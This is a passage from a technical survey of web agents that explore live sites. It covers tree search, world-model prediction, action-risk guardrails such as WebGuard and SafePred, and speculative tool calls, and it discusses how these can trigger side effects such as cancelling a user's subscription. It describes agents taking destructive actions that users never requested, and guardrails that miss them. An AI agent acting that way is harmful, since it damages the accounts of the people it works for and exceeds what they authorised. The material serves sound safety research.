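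Scripts in browsers can already send QUERY requests. In tests by Wright (2026), Chrome and Firefox stored the answer to a repeated GET but not to a repeated QUERY. An agent that ran searches early would therefore have to store the results itself. A site still needs a script to send a QUERY from its search page, though Wright mentions a separate proposal to let HTML forms do so.

When a script on one origin sends a QUERY request to another, the browser first asks the second server for permission. In reply to Wright, van Kesteren (2026) confirmed that this is intended. He also rejected a suggestion that browsers convert a lower-case "query" to "QUERY", so a developer who types "query" sends a different method, which a server may refuse.

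### How agents identify themselves to sites

Browsers label prefetch requests so that sites can treat them differently from visits. Agent operators instead mostly disclose whose program is making the request.

OpenAI calls the program that visits pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question ChatGPT-User. The name appears in the User-Agent header, which identifies a client's software, and OpenAI publishes the IP addresses the program uses. In its crawler documentation, OpenAI does not specify whether the program sends cookies or runs scripts, and it describes no marker for pages fetched speculatively. It does warn that robots.txt rules may not apply, because a user started the visit.

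Google takes the same view of the fetchers that its users start, which generally ignore robots.txt. These include agents that browse and act from Google's machines under the name Google-Agent. According to PPC Land's *google agent joins the crawler list*, Google added this name to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and warned that anyone can forge a User-Agent header.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its bots honour robots.txt. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* quotes the company's description of Claude-User, which visits pages to answer users' questions, and says site owners can block it.

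The argument for ignoring robots.txt is reasonable when a user asks the agent to read a specific page, but weaker when the agent chooses the page itself. An agent that tries dozens of links on a start page in advance is behaving much like a crawler, because the user started the task but did not pick those links. The agent may also be ignoring the file that MDN advises developers to check for unsafe addresses.

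Some operators have added proof of identity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the company's remote browser signs every request with a cryptographic key, and sites can check the signature against a public key. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the body that publishes the HTTP specifications, proposes a common method for this, partly so that sites can treat human and automated traffic differently. Google is experimenting with the same approach.

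A signature can be the only visible sign that a request came from an agent. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that requests from this OpenAI agent may have a User-Agent header like ordinary Chrome's. Willison saw this in August 2025 when he inspected a request from the agent. The signature in his example covered the site's host name, the method, the path and the name of the agent's operator. It did not cover the reason for the request, so the site could verify that ChatGPT had requested "Cancel" but not whether the user had asked it to.

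The table compares these ways of opening a page. "Unknown" means that the documentation discussed above does not settle the point.

| Way of opening a page | User's cookies sent | Scripts run | Speculation announced | Effects deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser prefetch | Yes within the same site; no prefetch from another site that has set cookies | No | Yes, as "prefetch" | Effects of scripts only, unless the site defers the rest |
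| Browser prerender | Yes, and only within the same site | Yes | Yes, as "prefetch;prerender" | Some browser features; not the requests that scripts send |
| Agent's text fetcher | No; unknown for ChatGPT-User | No; unknown for ChatGPT-User | Unknown; ChatGPT-User gives its name | No, unless the site defers them |
| Agent in a signed-in browser | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Not by the browser, if the agent uses an ordinary tab |

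A subscription service might follow all the advice for browsers by excluding "Cancel" from its speculation rules and holding back side effects whenever it receives a Sec-Purpose header. But if an agent in the user's browser opens "Cancel" in an ordinary tab to look for the fee, the server receives a normal visit and neither protection applies. Agent developers could reduce this risk by sending "Sec-Purpose: prefetch" with every speculative request. Sites that already check for the header would then hold back side effects, but a site that ignores it would still end the subscription.

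## Agents that explore live websites to plan, 2024 and 2025

A browser that reads ahead stops at the next page, but an agent that explores a site may go several pages deep, pressing buttons and filling in forms to compare where different routes lead. Researchers developed this method on copies of websites that they ran themselves, where a mistaken order did no harm, and much of the method depends on using such copies.

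### How a tree search works

In a tree search, each page state is a point from which several actions branch off, and each action leads to a new page state. The program that Koh and colleagues built keeps a list of page states with scores, and repeats these steps:

1. It takes the page state with the highest score and returns the browser to it.
2. A language model looks at the user's request and recent screenshots, and judges whether the task has succeeded, has failed, or is unfinished but on the right track. These verdicts count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and the average of 20 verdicts becomes the score.
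3. If the score is high enough, or the program has used up its budget, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page state so far.
4. Otherwise the model proposes actions. The program carries out the five it proposes most often and adds the resulting page states to the list.

Koh and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, varying how many page states it could search. The agent solved 24.5% of the tasks without search, 32.0% with a budget of 5 states, and 37.0% with the usual budget of 20. The gain on the full WebArena benchmark was smaller, but developers still had a reason to let their agents explore more.

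These agents find out what an action does by carrying it out. Koh and colleagues warn that on real sites the search must exclude destructive actions, which they define as actions that irreversibly change a site and are difficult to back out of, such as placing an order. They suggest a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, hand-written rules that put certain pages off limits, or a constraint in the function that scores page states. They tested none of these. A constraint in the scoring function would come too late in their algorithm, which scores a page state only after carrying out the action that leads to it.

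They also compared the search with a simpler method: attempting the whole task several times and keeping the best attempt. Its success rate levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts. They point out that this method is also harder to make safe, because the program can score an attempt only after the agent has finished it. In a live shop, seven attempts at a purchase could mean seven orders.

### Resetting a test site and a live one

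To go back, the program resets to the starting point, usually the site's home page, and replays its steps from there. Koh and colleagues preferred this to the browser's "Back" button, which can lose the scroll position and any text in a form. They do not mention the site's database when they describe the reset. If the reset covered only the browser, the orders from abandoned branches would have stayed in the database, even on the test site.

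A researcher can restore the database too, because the test sites run in containers (packages that hold a program together with its files). *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, a 2026 paper on training agents, describes a method that saves a container between two actions, including the memory of its running programs and of the browser, and then starts several copies from that point. The agent can try a different action in each copy without repeating the earlier ones. The paper does not guarantee that a restored copy will behave identically if external services are involved.

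A live subscription service consists largely of such external parts. Its database is on the provider's machines, and the agent has no right to restore it. Some effects also reach beyond the site, for example when the provider sends an e-mail or charges a card. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly notes that, for software agents in general, external services, permissions and irreversible transactions can all remove ways of recovering from an action.

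*Planarian* (2026) presents a tool that can save and roll back both local files and remote state, such as a database. The tool presumably needs access to the remote system to do this. A company could grant that access to its own databases, but a subscription service is unlikely to let a customer's agent roll back its records.

If an agent replays its steps on a live site, it may repeat their effects. Suppose a site's account page has a button that e-mails the user her contract and then shows a page with four links. A search that presses the button again before trying each link sends her four copies. Similarly, replaying a step that adds a product to a cart adds another one.

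The agent may not notice, because the page can look almost the same after each replay. *TreeCUA* (2026), a method for exploring desktop software, resets a virtual machine, replays the earlier actions and compares screenshots. It accepts the result if the root mean square difference between the pixels is below 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, almost 800 pixels could turn from black to white within that limit, so a small cart counter could change from 1 to 2 and still pass. This hardly matters in TreeCUA, which starts each replay from a clean machine, but on a live site the same check would miss the second item in the cart.

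### How quickly small risks add up

There is no good figure for how often an action that an agent tries on a live site changes something, so this example uses an invented rate of 1%. If each action has a chance *p* of changing something, the chance of at least one change in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, this gives 18% for 20 tries and 39% for 50.

Twenty tries is a small number for a tree search. Read literally, the algorithm published by Koh and colleagues can carry out five actions from each of 19 page states before it uses up its budget of 20. Those 95 tries, not counting replays, would give a 62% chance of at least one change.

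The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is unrealistic because the same developers usually built all the links on a site. In the extreme case, every action changes something on one site in a hundred, and no action does on the other 99. The average rate is still 1%, but an agent that makes 20 tries on one site now has a 1% chance of causing 20 changes and a 99% chance of causing none. The expected number of changes is 0.2, the same as with independent tries.

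The rate also depends on the task. An agent looking up a weather forecast has little reason to open anything dangerous. In the subscription example, the page that "Cancel" opens may show the fee for leaving, so the search is likely to score that link highly on all five accounts.

### How WebOperator handles destructive actions

*WebOperator*, published in December 2025, addresses the problem that Koh and colleagues left open. Its search distinguishes temporary state, such as the scroll position, an open menu or the set of open tabs, from persistent state, which includes data on the server and data that the browser stores, such as cookies. An action counts as destructive if it changes persistent state. This definition is broader than Koh and colleagues' because it includes changes that the user can reverse, such as pausing a subscription.

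The program also scores actions before carrying them out. A model writes a checklist of steps towards the user's goal and estimates how much each proposed action would advance that goal. The agent can therefore reject an action without trying it, which the earlier search could not do.

Before a click, a few simple rules decide whether the action might be destructive:

- If the user is not signed in, no action is destructive.
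- A click on anything other than a button is safe, which includes every link.
- A click on a button is safe if its label suggests navigation or something passing, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". It is also safe if the button opens a pop-up or is disabled.
- A click on any other button may be destructive, and so may pressing Enter, because this often submits a form.

The program tries safe actions before destructive ones. If its list of possible actions gets too long, it keeps only the destructive action with the highest score.

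After each action, the program checks the network traffic. It treats a GET request as a sign that the action only read data, and a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request as a strong sign that it changed something. If the program concludes that something changed, it discards all earlier page states and starts a new search tree from the current page. This makes sense because the stored pages show the site as it was before the change, and a route that worked then may now lead somewhere else. But the reset affects only the agent's plan and doesn't undo changes on the website, such as a cancelled subscription.

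To return to an earlier page state, the program opens a parallel tab at the nearest page that has its own address and stays the same when reloaded. It then repeats only the steps after that page, rather than starting again from the home page. It compares the relevant part of each page with a stored copy. If they match, the parallel tab replaces the old one. If they differ, the program closes the parallel tab and gives up on that route.

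This design prevents some of the repeated effects that the older method would have on a live site. Once the traffic check detects a change, the search never goes back to a point before it, so it won't replay the action that caused it. If the check misses a change, the search may still replay the action.

### The account page under these rules

If "Cancel" is a button, the rules work fairly well. The program flags the button, opens "Details" and the other safe pages first, and may find the fee there. But once no safe actions are left, the published algorithm can go on to the highest-scoring destructive action without asking the user to approve it.

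If "Cancel" is a link, the program treats it as safe and may open it early. If the site then ends the subscription in response to the GET request, the traffic check does not flag it, because it is a GET. The search tree stays unchanged, and the agent continues to plan as if the subscription still existed. Both checks assume that links and GET requests only read data, the same assumption that failed with Google Web Accelerator in 2005.

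*WebOperator* gives logging out as an example of a destructive action, but many sites use an ordinary link for it. Clicking that link would pass the check before the click and, if the site signs the user out with a GET request, the check afterwards too. The agent would probably notice only when it tried to go back and found a sign-in form instead of the page it had stored.

The rule about users who are not signed in also has gaps, such as unsubscribe links in e-mails and shops that accept guest orders.

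The opposite error is less serious because it slows the agent without harming the user. If the subscription site sends its invoice search as a POST, the traffic check may mistake the search for a change and discard a valid search tree.

These habits extend beyond one program. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work partway through, sorts actions by whether the agent can undo them, and lists fetching a web page among those that leave the world unchanged. It calls these actions "idempotent", though the matching HTTP term is "safe".

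The traffic check also comes too late to protect the account. Browser automation tools can intercept a request before it leaves the browser, so a stricter design could apply the same test earlier and hold each POST until the user had approved it or a more careful model had examined it. This would stop a "Cancel" button that sends a POST, but not a "Cancel" link that sends a GET.

### Whether a parallel tab is separate

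According to *WebOperator*, giving up on a route in the parallel tab leaves the main environment unchanged. That is true of the page in the main tab, but actions taken in the parallel tab may still have changed the user's account.

Two tabs in the same browser normally share cookies, so a site treats requests from either as coming from the same user. The paper confirms that when the program opens a new tab to check whether an address is valid, that tab keeps the user's sessions and sign-ins. It does not say whether the tab used for backtracking keeps them, but it presumably does, because otherwise it could not reopen pages behind a sign-in. Even if that tab had separate cookies and its own signed-in session, it would still reach the same account on the same server. Closing the tab therefore does not undo anything the server has already done.

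The paper's pseudocode also differs from its text. In the text, the program compares the page with the stored copy before it repeats each action, but in the pseudocode it does so afterwards. If the software follows the pseudocode, it detects that a page has changed one action too late.

The check for valid addresses is more worrying. When the model proposes going directly to an address, the program may first load that address in a new tab to see whether it works. It does this before it has scored the candidates or chosen one. If the model proposed "/subscriptions/17/cancel" on a site that cancels by GET, the check alone would end the subscription, even if the agent then rejected that candidate. As with the accelerator, no "Are you sure?" prompt would appear. This follows from the description of the program, but the paper does not report such a case.

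Testing whether a page stays the same when reloaded may have a similar effect. If the program reloads the page to do this, it sends the GET request a second time, which would undo the effect of a "Pause" link that works as a switch.

The developers say in their discussion of limitations that the rules may fail on unusual sites and let through irreversible changes. They add that backtracking in a parallel tab is a reliable backup when this happens. Backtracking may well keep the search from relying on wrong information about the site, but it can't restore the user's subscription.

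### What the tests measured

*WebOperator* solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks with a budget of 20 steps per task, but only 24.4% with a budget of 5. About 40% of the tasks it solved required backtracking at least once.

Only about 37% of the actions that the rules flagged in advance were destructive. The developers accept this in exchange for a cautious check that takes little computation. But the figure depends on the traffic check, which looks at the type of request and not at the site's database. It also doesn't measure how many destructive actions the rules missed. A link that changed something through a GET request would count as a correct decision at both stages.

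The developers also added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several proposed actions per step, no tree search | 85 | 54.84% |
| Plain tree search added | 80 | 51.61% |
| Handling of destructive actions and direct return to stable pages added | 80 | 51.61% |
| Rules for choosing the next action added | 91 | 58.71% |
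| Backtracking in a parallel tab added | 93 | 60.00% |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. Handling destructive actions did not change the total, because the agent solved four more tasks on the discussion site but four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so the handling of destructive actions cannot explain the loss there. Differences this small may be noise, or may come from the new way of returning to pages. Handling destructive actions may still have contributed to the next gain, since the rules for choosing actions postpone the risky ones.

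More importantly, the table counts completed tasks but not unwanted changes made along the way, so it cannot show whether the safeguards made the agent safer. An agent that accidentally cancelled a subscription and then correctly answered a question about prices could still count as successful.

The developers tested the agent on real websites, using 129 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark. It solved 63.57% of them, compared with 48.84% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. Most of the tasks were on sites such as arXiv, Hugging Face and Wolfram Alpha, which people can largely use without an account. They are therefore a reasonable test of whether the search works on live pages, but not of how it affects a user's account.

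### Search agents in 2026

WebArena scores have since risen well past 54.6%. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% on all 812 tasks. On the 179 tasks with a human score, its agent reached 80.4% and people 78.2%. At each step, the agent considers several actions and picks one before carrying any out. This and splitting long tasks into parts added only 1.3 percentage points on the full benchmark. The rest came from the model and how the program presents pages to it. A high score evidently no longer requires an agent to try out actions on the site before choosing one, which weakens the case for taking that risk.

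Scores from different years are only roughly comparable. Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's automatic scorer made a fair number of mistakes, both passing wrong answers and failing correct ones, so they had three people check its judgments. *WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks, repairs the faulty ones, and checks the site's stored data when a task is supposed to change something. For one baseline agent, these changes reduced the number of correct answers marked as failures by about 11%, so scores on the revised benchmark should be ranked separately. The newer *WebArena-Pro* (2026) leaves more room for improvement. Its best agents, running on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 62.3% of 300 tasks.

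Some search has moved to environments that a program can save and restore in full. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a search that saves the state of the software at verified milestones and tries different ways of finishing the task from there. The search is meant to collect training examples, so its mistakes happen before any user is involved.

*TreeFlex* (2026) lets the model direct its own search. The model saves its work as nodes in a tree and can later continue from any of them. It can also propose a solution, which becomes the answer only after the model has reviewed it in a separate role. This separates trying out solutions from deciding on one more clearly than older methods did. However, TreeFlex still relies on saved copies of the environment, and on a live site a click would take effect while the model was still trying things out.

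Another approach is to try fewer actions. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) splits a task into steps that must all succeed and alternatives of which only one must. In its example, an agent choosing a recipe opens the highest-ranked one, finds it suitable, and never opens the second, which scored almost the same. At the invented rate of 1% per action, trying 5 actions instead of 20 would reduce the chance of an unwanted change from 18% to 5%. But the agent carries out its top-ranked action immediately, so trying fewer actions doesn't help if it ranks "Cancel" first. It also has less chance to stop early when comparing the five subscriptions, because it needs the fee for each one.

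*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into three groups rather than just safe and destructive. Some have an exact inverse, some have none but can be followed by another action that leads to an acceptable result, and the rest are irreversible. Ending a subscription might belong to the second group if the user can sign up again, though perhaps at a higher price. An agent that used these groups could postpone "Cancel" for longer than "Pause", which it can reverse, but it would have to classify each link before opening it. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) goes partway by using a model to predict the page that each candidate action would lead to, so that the agent can reject a risky action without carrying it out.

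## Predicting what a click will do, 2024 to 2026

An agent can also predict the result of an action instead of trying it. Language models have learned from so many web pages that they can often describe what will happen after a click on "Details" or "Cancel". Predicting takes time and computation but sends nothing to the site. The agent can use predictions to choose the most promising action, or a separate program can use them to block a dangerous one.

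### How WebDreamer plans

In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented WebDreamer, a program meant as an alternative to live tree search. They wanted to avoid the irreversible actions that make backtracking unreliable on real sites. WebDreamer searches in a world model, a model that predicts how an environment will change after an action. The main version uses a prompted GPT-4o as the world model.

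The program repeats this loop on each page:

1. A language model proposes several actions, then reviews the list and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, the world model writes a short description of what would change on the page. If the program is set to look further ahead, it also proposes a next action on the predicted page and describes that result.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted path on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as in live tree search. The program averages the ratings over several predictions for the same action.
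4. The program carries out the action with the highest average in the real browser, reads the page that actually appears, and starts again.

The program chooses the action *a* that maximises score(sim(*o*, *a*)), where *o* is the current page, "sim" is the world model's prediction and "score" is the rating. The loop ends when the model proposes to stop, or when the program reaches its step limit or has repeated an action more than three times.

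Only the fourth step reaches the site. On the account page, WebDreamer could compare "Details", "Pause" and "Cancel" without opening any of them. But if it predicts that "Cancel" leads to a page with the fee, it may well rate that link highest and then click it.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with live tree search and with a reactive agent, which picks each action from the current page without looking ahead. They ran tree search only on VisualWebArena because the two Mind2Web benchmarks use real sites, which they could not reset.

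| Agent | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Live tree search | 26.2% | Not run | Not run |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

The last gain amounts to about five tasks. Still, WebDreamer came close to tree search on the test sites and was much faster. It averaged 179 seconds on a shopping task, compared with 786 for tree search and 88 for the reactive agent. It needed 4.5 real actions per task, the same as the reactive agent, while tree search needed 11.4.

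WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model began to propose actions that were not available on the predicted page, and every path started to look plausible. WebDreamer would therefore be poor at predicting a charge that appears three pages after a click.

### World models trained for the web

Because GPT-4o was slow and expensive for this purpose, Gu and colleagues also trained a small world model, Dreamer-7B. WebDreamer solved 35.0% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks and 24.0% of the Mind2Web-Live tasks with Dreamer-7B, almost as many as with GPT-4o.

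A program collected the training data, over 3.1 million interactions, by opening pages from a public index of the web and clicking, typing and choosing options largely at random. A second model then compared screenshots from before and after each action and described the difference. The researchers later removed potentially harmful material from the data, but this could not undo anything the clicks had done to the sites. The program presumably had no accounts on them, which would have limited the damage but would also mean that Dreamer-7B learned little about account pages.

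*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the world model together with the agent. The agent attempts tasks on live sites, and its successful attempts become training data for both models. The world model learns to predict the full next page as a text outline of its elements. It can then replace a web server to give the agent extra practice, or let the agent look several steps ahead during a task. Fang and colleagues report a 10% improvement over an earlier self-training method.

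They accept that the world model will sometimes invent pages, because the agent only has to learn to choose actions flexibly. That is reasonable when the agent is practicing. On a user's real account, however, the model could predict a confirmation page that doesn't exist, and the agent could click the link expecting to be asked to confirm first.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves most of an agent's training off the live web, partly because the agent might buy things, change accounts or submit data by mistake. Its world model predicts what an action would change, then generates the new page. The agent learns from these predicted pages by reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding successful attempts. Randomly mixing in recordings of experts' real visits keeps the training stable. Ding and colleagues report consistent gains on WebArena and WebVoyager.

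This protects websites during training, but it doesn't necessarily produce a more careful agent. The reward is 1 if a model judges the task complete and 0 otherwise. If the agent cancels an imaginary subscription on the way to the right answer, it still gets the full reward.

### Whether prediction still helps agents finish tasks

By late 2026 there was reason to doubt that world models add much even to task success. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step, one model proposed three actions and a judge picked one. The researchers varied the information they gave the judge about what each action would do. In one condition they provided real screenshots of the results, obtained by saving the virtual machine, carrying out each action and resetting.

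They also varied whether the agent had a tutorial for its task. People checked the tutorials for 110 of the 360 tasks by following them. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the others after searching the web. The table gives success rates for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-32B, with up to 50 steps per task. R-WoM is a recent method that predicts results in text.

| What the judge received | Without tutorial | With tutorial |
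|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| WebDreamer's text predictions, two steps | 47.5% | Not run |
| R-WoM's text predictions, two steps | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps | 50.6% | 57.7% |

The tutorial raised the agent's score by ten percentage points. Adding a true view of the next two steps raised it by another 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

WebDreamer's predictions made no difference here, but Gu and colleagues had found that most of their gain disappeared when they removed the simulation and let the scorer rate the actions directly. The two results are hard to compare because Nguyen and colleagues adapted WebDreamer to desktop tasks and used newer models, all from one family. Their judges may have been good enough to choose actions without the predictions.

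They also examined 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had seen real screenshots of the actions' results. Most often, the agent misjudged whether the task was finished. The judge also often failed to identify which action would make progress. Gemini sorted the failures, so the categories are approximate, but they suggest that better predictions alone would not have helped much.

For the user with the subscriptions, a tutorial may also be a safer source than a prediction. If the provider's help page is up to date and explains that "Cancel" shows the fee before ending a subscription, that page is better evidence than the word on the link.

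### Predicting the page and predicting the damage

These success rates, like WebOperator's, do not count unwanted changes. WebDreamer rates progress towards the goal and has no separate rating for harm. Dreamer-7B was trained on differences between screenshots, so its training left out effects that don't show on the screen, such as an e-mail sent to someone else. Such effects would not appear even in the real screenshots in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

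A correct prediction can also fail to warn the agent of a bad result. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafePred* that predicting a state is not the same as predicting a risk. An agent might accurately predict that "the page will show that the subscription has ended", but it also needs a rule that this is a bad result for a user who asked only for a comparison.

A system can warn about a click without predicting the next page in any detail, because it only has to recognise that the click is dangerous.

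### How WebGuard classifies actions

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for training and testing guardrails, programs that check an agent's proposed action before it runs. It contains 4,939 actions from 193 real websites, each in one of three tiers:

- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
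- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as signing out, changing the language or adding something to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people or have legal or financial consequences. Examples are sending an e-mail, posting a review and deleting an account.

A "Cancel" link would presumably be HIGH if it ended the subscription at once, and SAFE if it only opened a page showing the fee.

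Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for every action that would change something. They filled in forms where necessary to judge the submit button in a realistic state. They carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was, and could then correct its tier. Anything they didn't mark on a page counted as SAFE. Three reviewers checked the results.

This procedure avoided affecting the websites, but as a result many labels record what an experienced person expected rather than what the server did. If a "Details" link had changed an account without any visible sign, the annotators would probably have left it labeled SAFE.

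Zheng and colleagues tested general models without further training, then trained a small one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the dataset. The table shows recall for HIGH actions, the share of them that the model classified as HIGH. The ranges cover two input formats, screenshots and text.

| Test set | GPT-4o | o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited sites | 24–44% | 26–31% | 14% | 86% |
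| New kinds of site (social and entertainment) | 39–41% | 32–39% | 22% | 67% |
| New sites of familiar kinds | 48–55% | 47–51% | 21% | 90% |
| New actions, mostly on familiar sites | 41–42% | 41–43% | 20% | 83% |

Over all four sets, training raised the small model's recall from 20% to 76%, and its accuracy across the three tiers from below 40% to 80%. The general models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But o3 and a version of Claude that reasoned at length before answering tended to underestimate high risks, so more reasoning alone did not solve the problem.

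A model can also achieve high recall for HIGH actions by marking too many actions as HIGH. In one input format, GPT-4o-mini recognised 64% to 80% of HIGH actions but only 7% to 22% of LOW ones. It presumably marked many of the other LOW actions as HIGH, and users would soon tire of approving every item they added to a cart.

### What recall means over 100 risky actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100 high-risk actions over several months that the user doesn't want. If the guardrail's recall is *r*, it misses 100 × (1 − *r*) of them on average. If the misses are independent, it catches all 100 with probability *r*^100.

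| Recall | Expected misses | Chance of no miss |
|---|---|---|
| 66.8% (trained model, new kinds of site) | 33 | Practically zero |
| 90.2% (trained model, new sites of familiar kinds) | 10 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Zheng and colleagues call a 95% detection rate intolerable for payments and legal commitments, since one risky action in 20 would get through. In practice, misses would cluster on a few sites, as with the risks of tree search, which changes the last column but not the expected number of misses.

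The example overstates the danger in one way, because the user can also set the guardrail to pause at LOW actions, and it would then catch a HIGH action that it had mistaken for LOW. Recall for HIGH actions alone doesn't show how often that would help. The drawback is that the agent would pause before every sign-out or change of language.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

Later guardrails assess more than an action's own risk. *OSGuard* (2026) compares each proposed action with the user's instruction and labels it allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it gives the reason, and the agent can revise its proposal up to twice. The "unrelated" label would be useful on the account page, where it could catch an agent ending a subscription when the task is to compare prices, even if the guardrail would not label that action unsafe.

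Chen and colleagues' guardrail, SafePred, combines a world model with written safety rules. The model describes an action's immediate result and its likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists the rules that either would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and its plan. SafePred is meant to catch actions that look reasonable at first. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get a project running, which breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

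With SafePred, a GPT-4o agent followed the rules in 99.0% of tasks on the OS-Harm benchmark, up from 87.0%, and in 97.6% on WASP, up from 54.8%. It also completed more tasks. But WASP tests resistance to prompt injection, which is a different problem from a misleading "Cancel" link. When Chen and colleagues tested how well several guardrails labeled individual steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, while two guardrails without a world model reached 89.4% and 89.5%. Much of SafePred's benefit may therefore come from the advice it gives the agent.

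Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the general approach with four newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). In digital office tasks, requiring a world model to approve each action raised all four agents' scores for keeping to the safety limits by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. But three of the agents completed less of their work, and the average task used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks done both successfully and safely rose for only one model. Offering the predictions only as advice produced no consistent benefit.

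When predictions were also checked against recorded tasks, several models became much worse at recognising risks beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy held up. Most steps are harmless, so a model can miss most risks and still have high overall accuracy.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the predictions given to one agent. With normal predictions, it scored 85.1 for safety and 82.4 for task completion. When they inverted the predictions, its safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. The agent evidently looked safer because it got so little done. Trying each action first in a separate copy of the environment gave scores of 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, no better than predicting the result. Seeing the true result of one step did not stop the agent from doing something unsafe later.

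*AIRGuard* (2026) limits the effect of unreliable predictions. A prediction of high risk can tighten the controls, but a prediction of low risk cannot permit an action that the user's task or the rules do not cover. If the user asked only for a comparison, a confident prediction that "Cancel" just shows the fee would not authorise the agent to end a subscription.

### What the page cannot show

Clicking "Cancel" can end a subscription immediately on one service but not on another, even when their account pages are identical. A program that sees only the page must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one. A larger model does not help, because the difference is in the server's code.

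Two later projects acknowledge versions of this problem. *MobileGrail* (2026), which trains guardrails for phone apps, notes that a guardrail cannot predict before a tap whether another confirmation screen will follow. Its scoring accepts a warning about a control that appears to complete an unauthorised operation, even if a confirmation screen does follow. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) covers deceptive pages, where a selected option or saved setting can give an action that fits the task an extra consequence. For example, a "Continue" button might also order an add-on that the site had ticked in advance. The proposed defence looks for such conditions and changes them before the agent clicks, but it also has no access to the server's code and must infer them from what the browser shows.

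The reply is that websites resemble one another. People also have to guess what a button does from its label, so designers have good reason to follow conventions. WebGuard offers some evidence for this. After training on other sites, the small model recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new sites of familiar kinds but 67% on new kinds of site, so the conventions carry over only in part. The annotators also often relied on appearances, so the test is least reliable for actions whose appearance is misleading.

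Models can also rely too much on a label. Zheng and colleagues found that models marked a "Checkout" button as HIGH although clicking it did not place an order. That mistake makes the user pause needlessly, but rating a button too low might leave her with a subscription she didn't want.

An agent can take this difference into account without knowing what the server will do. It should ask the user before clicking when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the click causes a loss, *L* is the size of that loss, and *c* is the time and annoyance of being asked. If losing a subscription is as bad as answering 50 needless questions, the agent should ask whenever the chance of losing it is above 2%. "Details" is probably well below that on most sites and "Cancel" well above it. The agent can therefore use the labels to decide which of the two links to ask about, even though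 it can't tell from them whether this particular "Cancel" is harmless.

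## Running tool calls early, 2025 and 2026

Asking the user before a risky click protects her but makes her wait. Speculative tool calls are meant to shorten the wait by starting a tool before the agent calls it. A wrong guess wastes a little computing if the tool runs a search, but it can cost money if the tool makes a payment. Most of the systems researchers built in 2025 and 2026 therefore restrict which tools may run on a guess.

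### How a speculative call works

Nichols and colleagues overlap the main model's thinking with the tool's work in these steps:

1. The program sends the same conversation to the main model and to a much smaller, faster one.
2. The small model soon proposes a tool call. The program starts that tool at once and notes the call in a table, while the main model is still thinking.
3. When the main model has finished, the program checks whether it asked for a tool and looks for the same call in the table.
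4. If the call is there, the program uses the early result, waiting for the tool to finish if necessary. If not, it runs the tool in the ordinary way and ignores the early result.

The program can also request several guesses and start a tool for each different one. This makes a correct guess more likely, but it also leads to more unneeded calls.

Let *G* be the time the main model takes, *g* the time the small model takes, *T* the time the tool takes, and *P* the chance that the guess is right. The average time for one step is then

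*P* × max(*G*, *g* + *T*) + (1 − *P*) × (*G* + *T*).

Suppose the main model needs 5 seconds, the small model 1 second, and the tool, which reads a page, 2 seconds. Without speculation, the step takes 7 seconds. If the small model guesses right, the step takes 5 seconds, because the tool finishes before the main model does. If it guesses wrong, the step still takes 7. If it guesses right 70% of the time, the average is 5.6 seconds, so speculation saves an average of 1.4 seconds, or 70% of the 2-second read.

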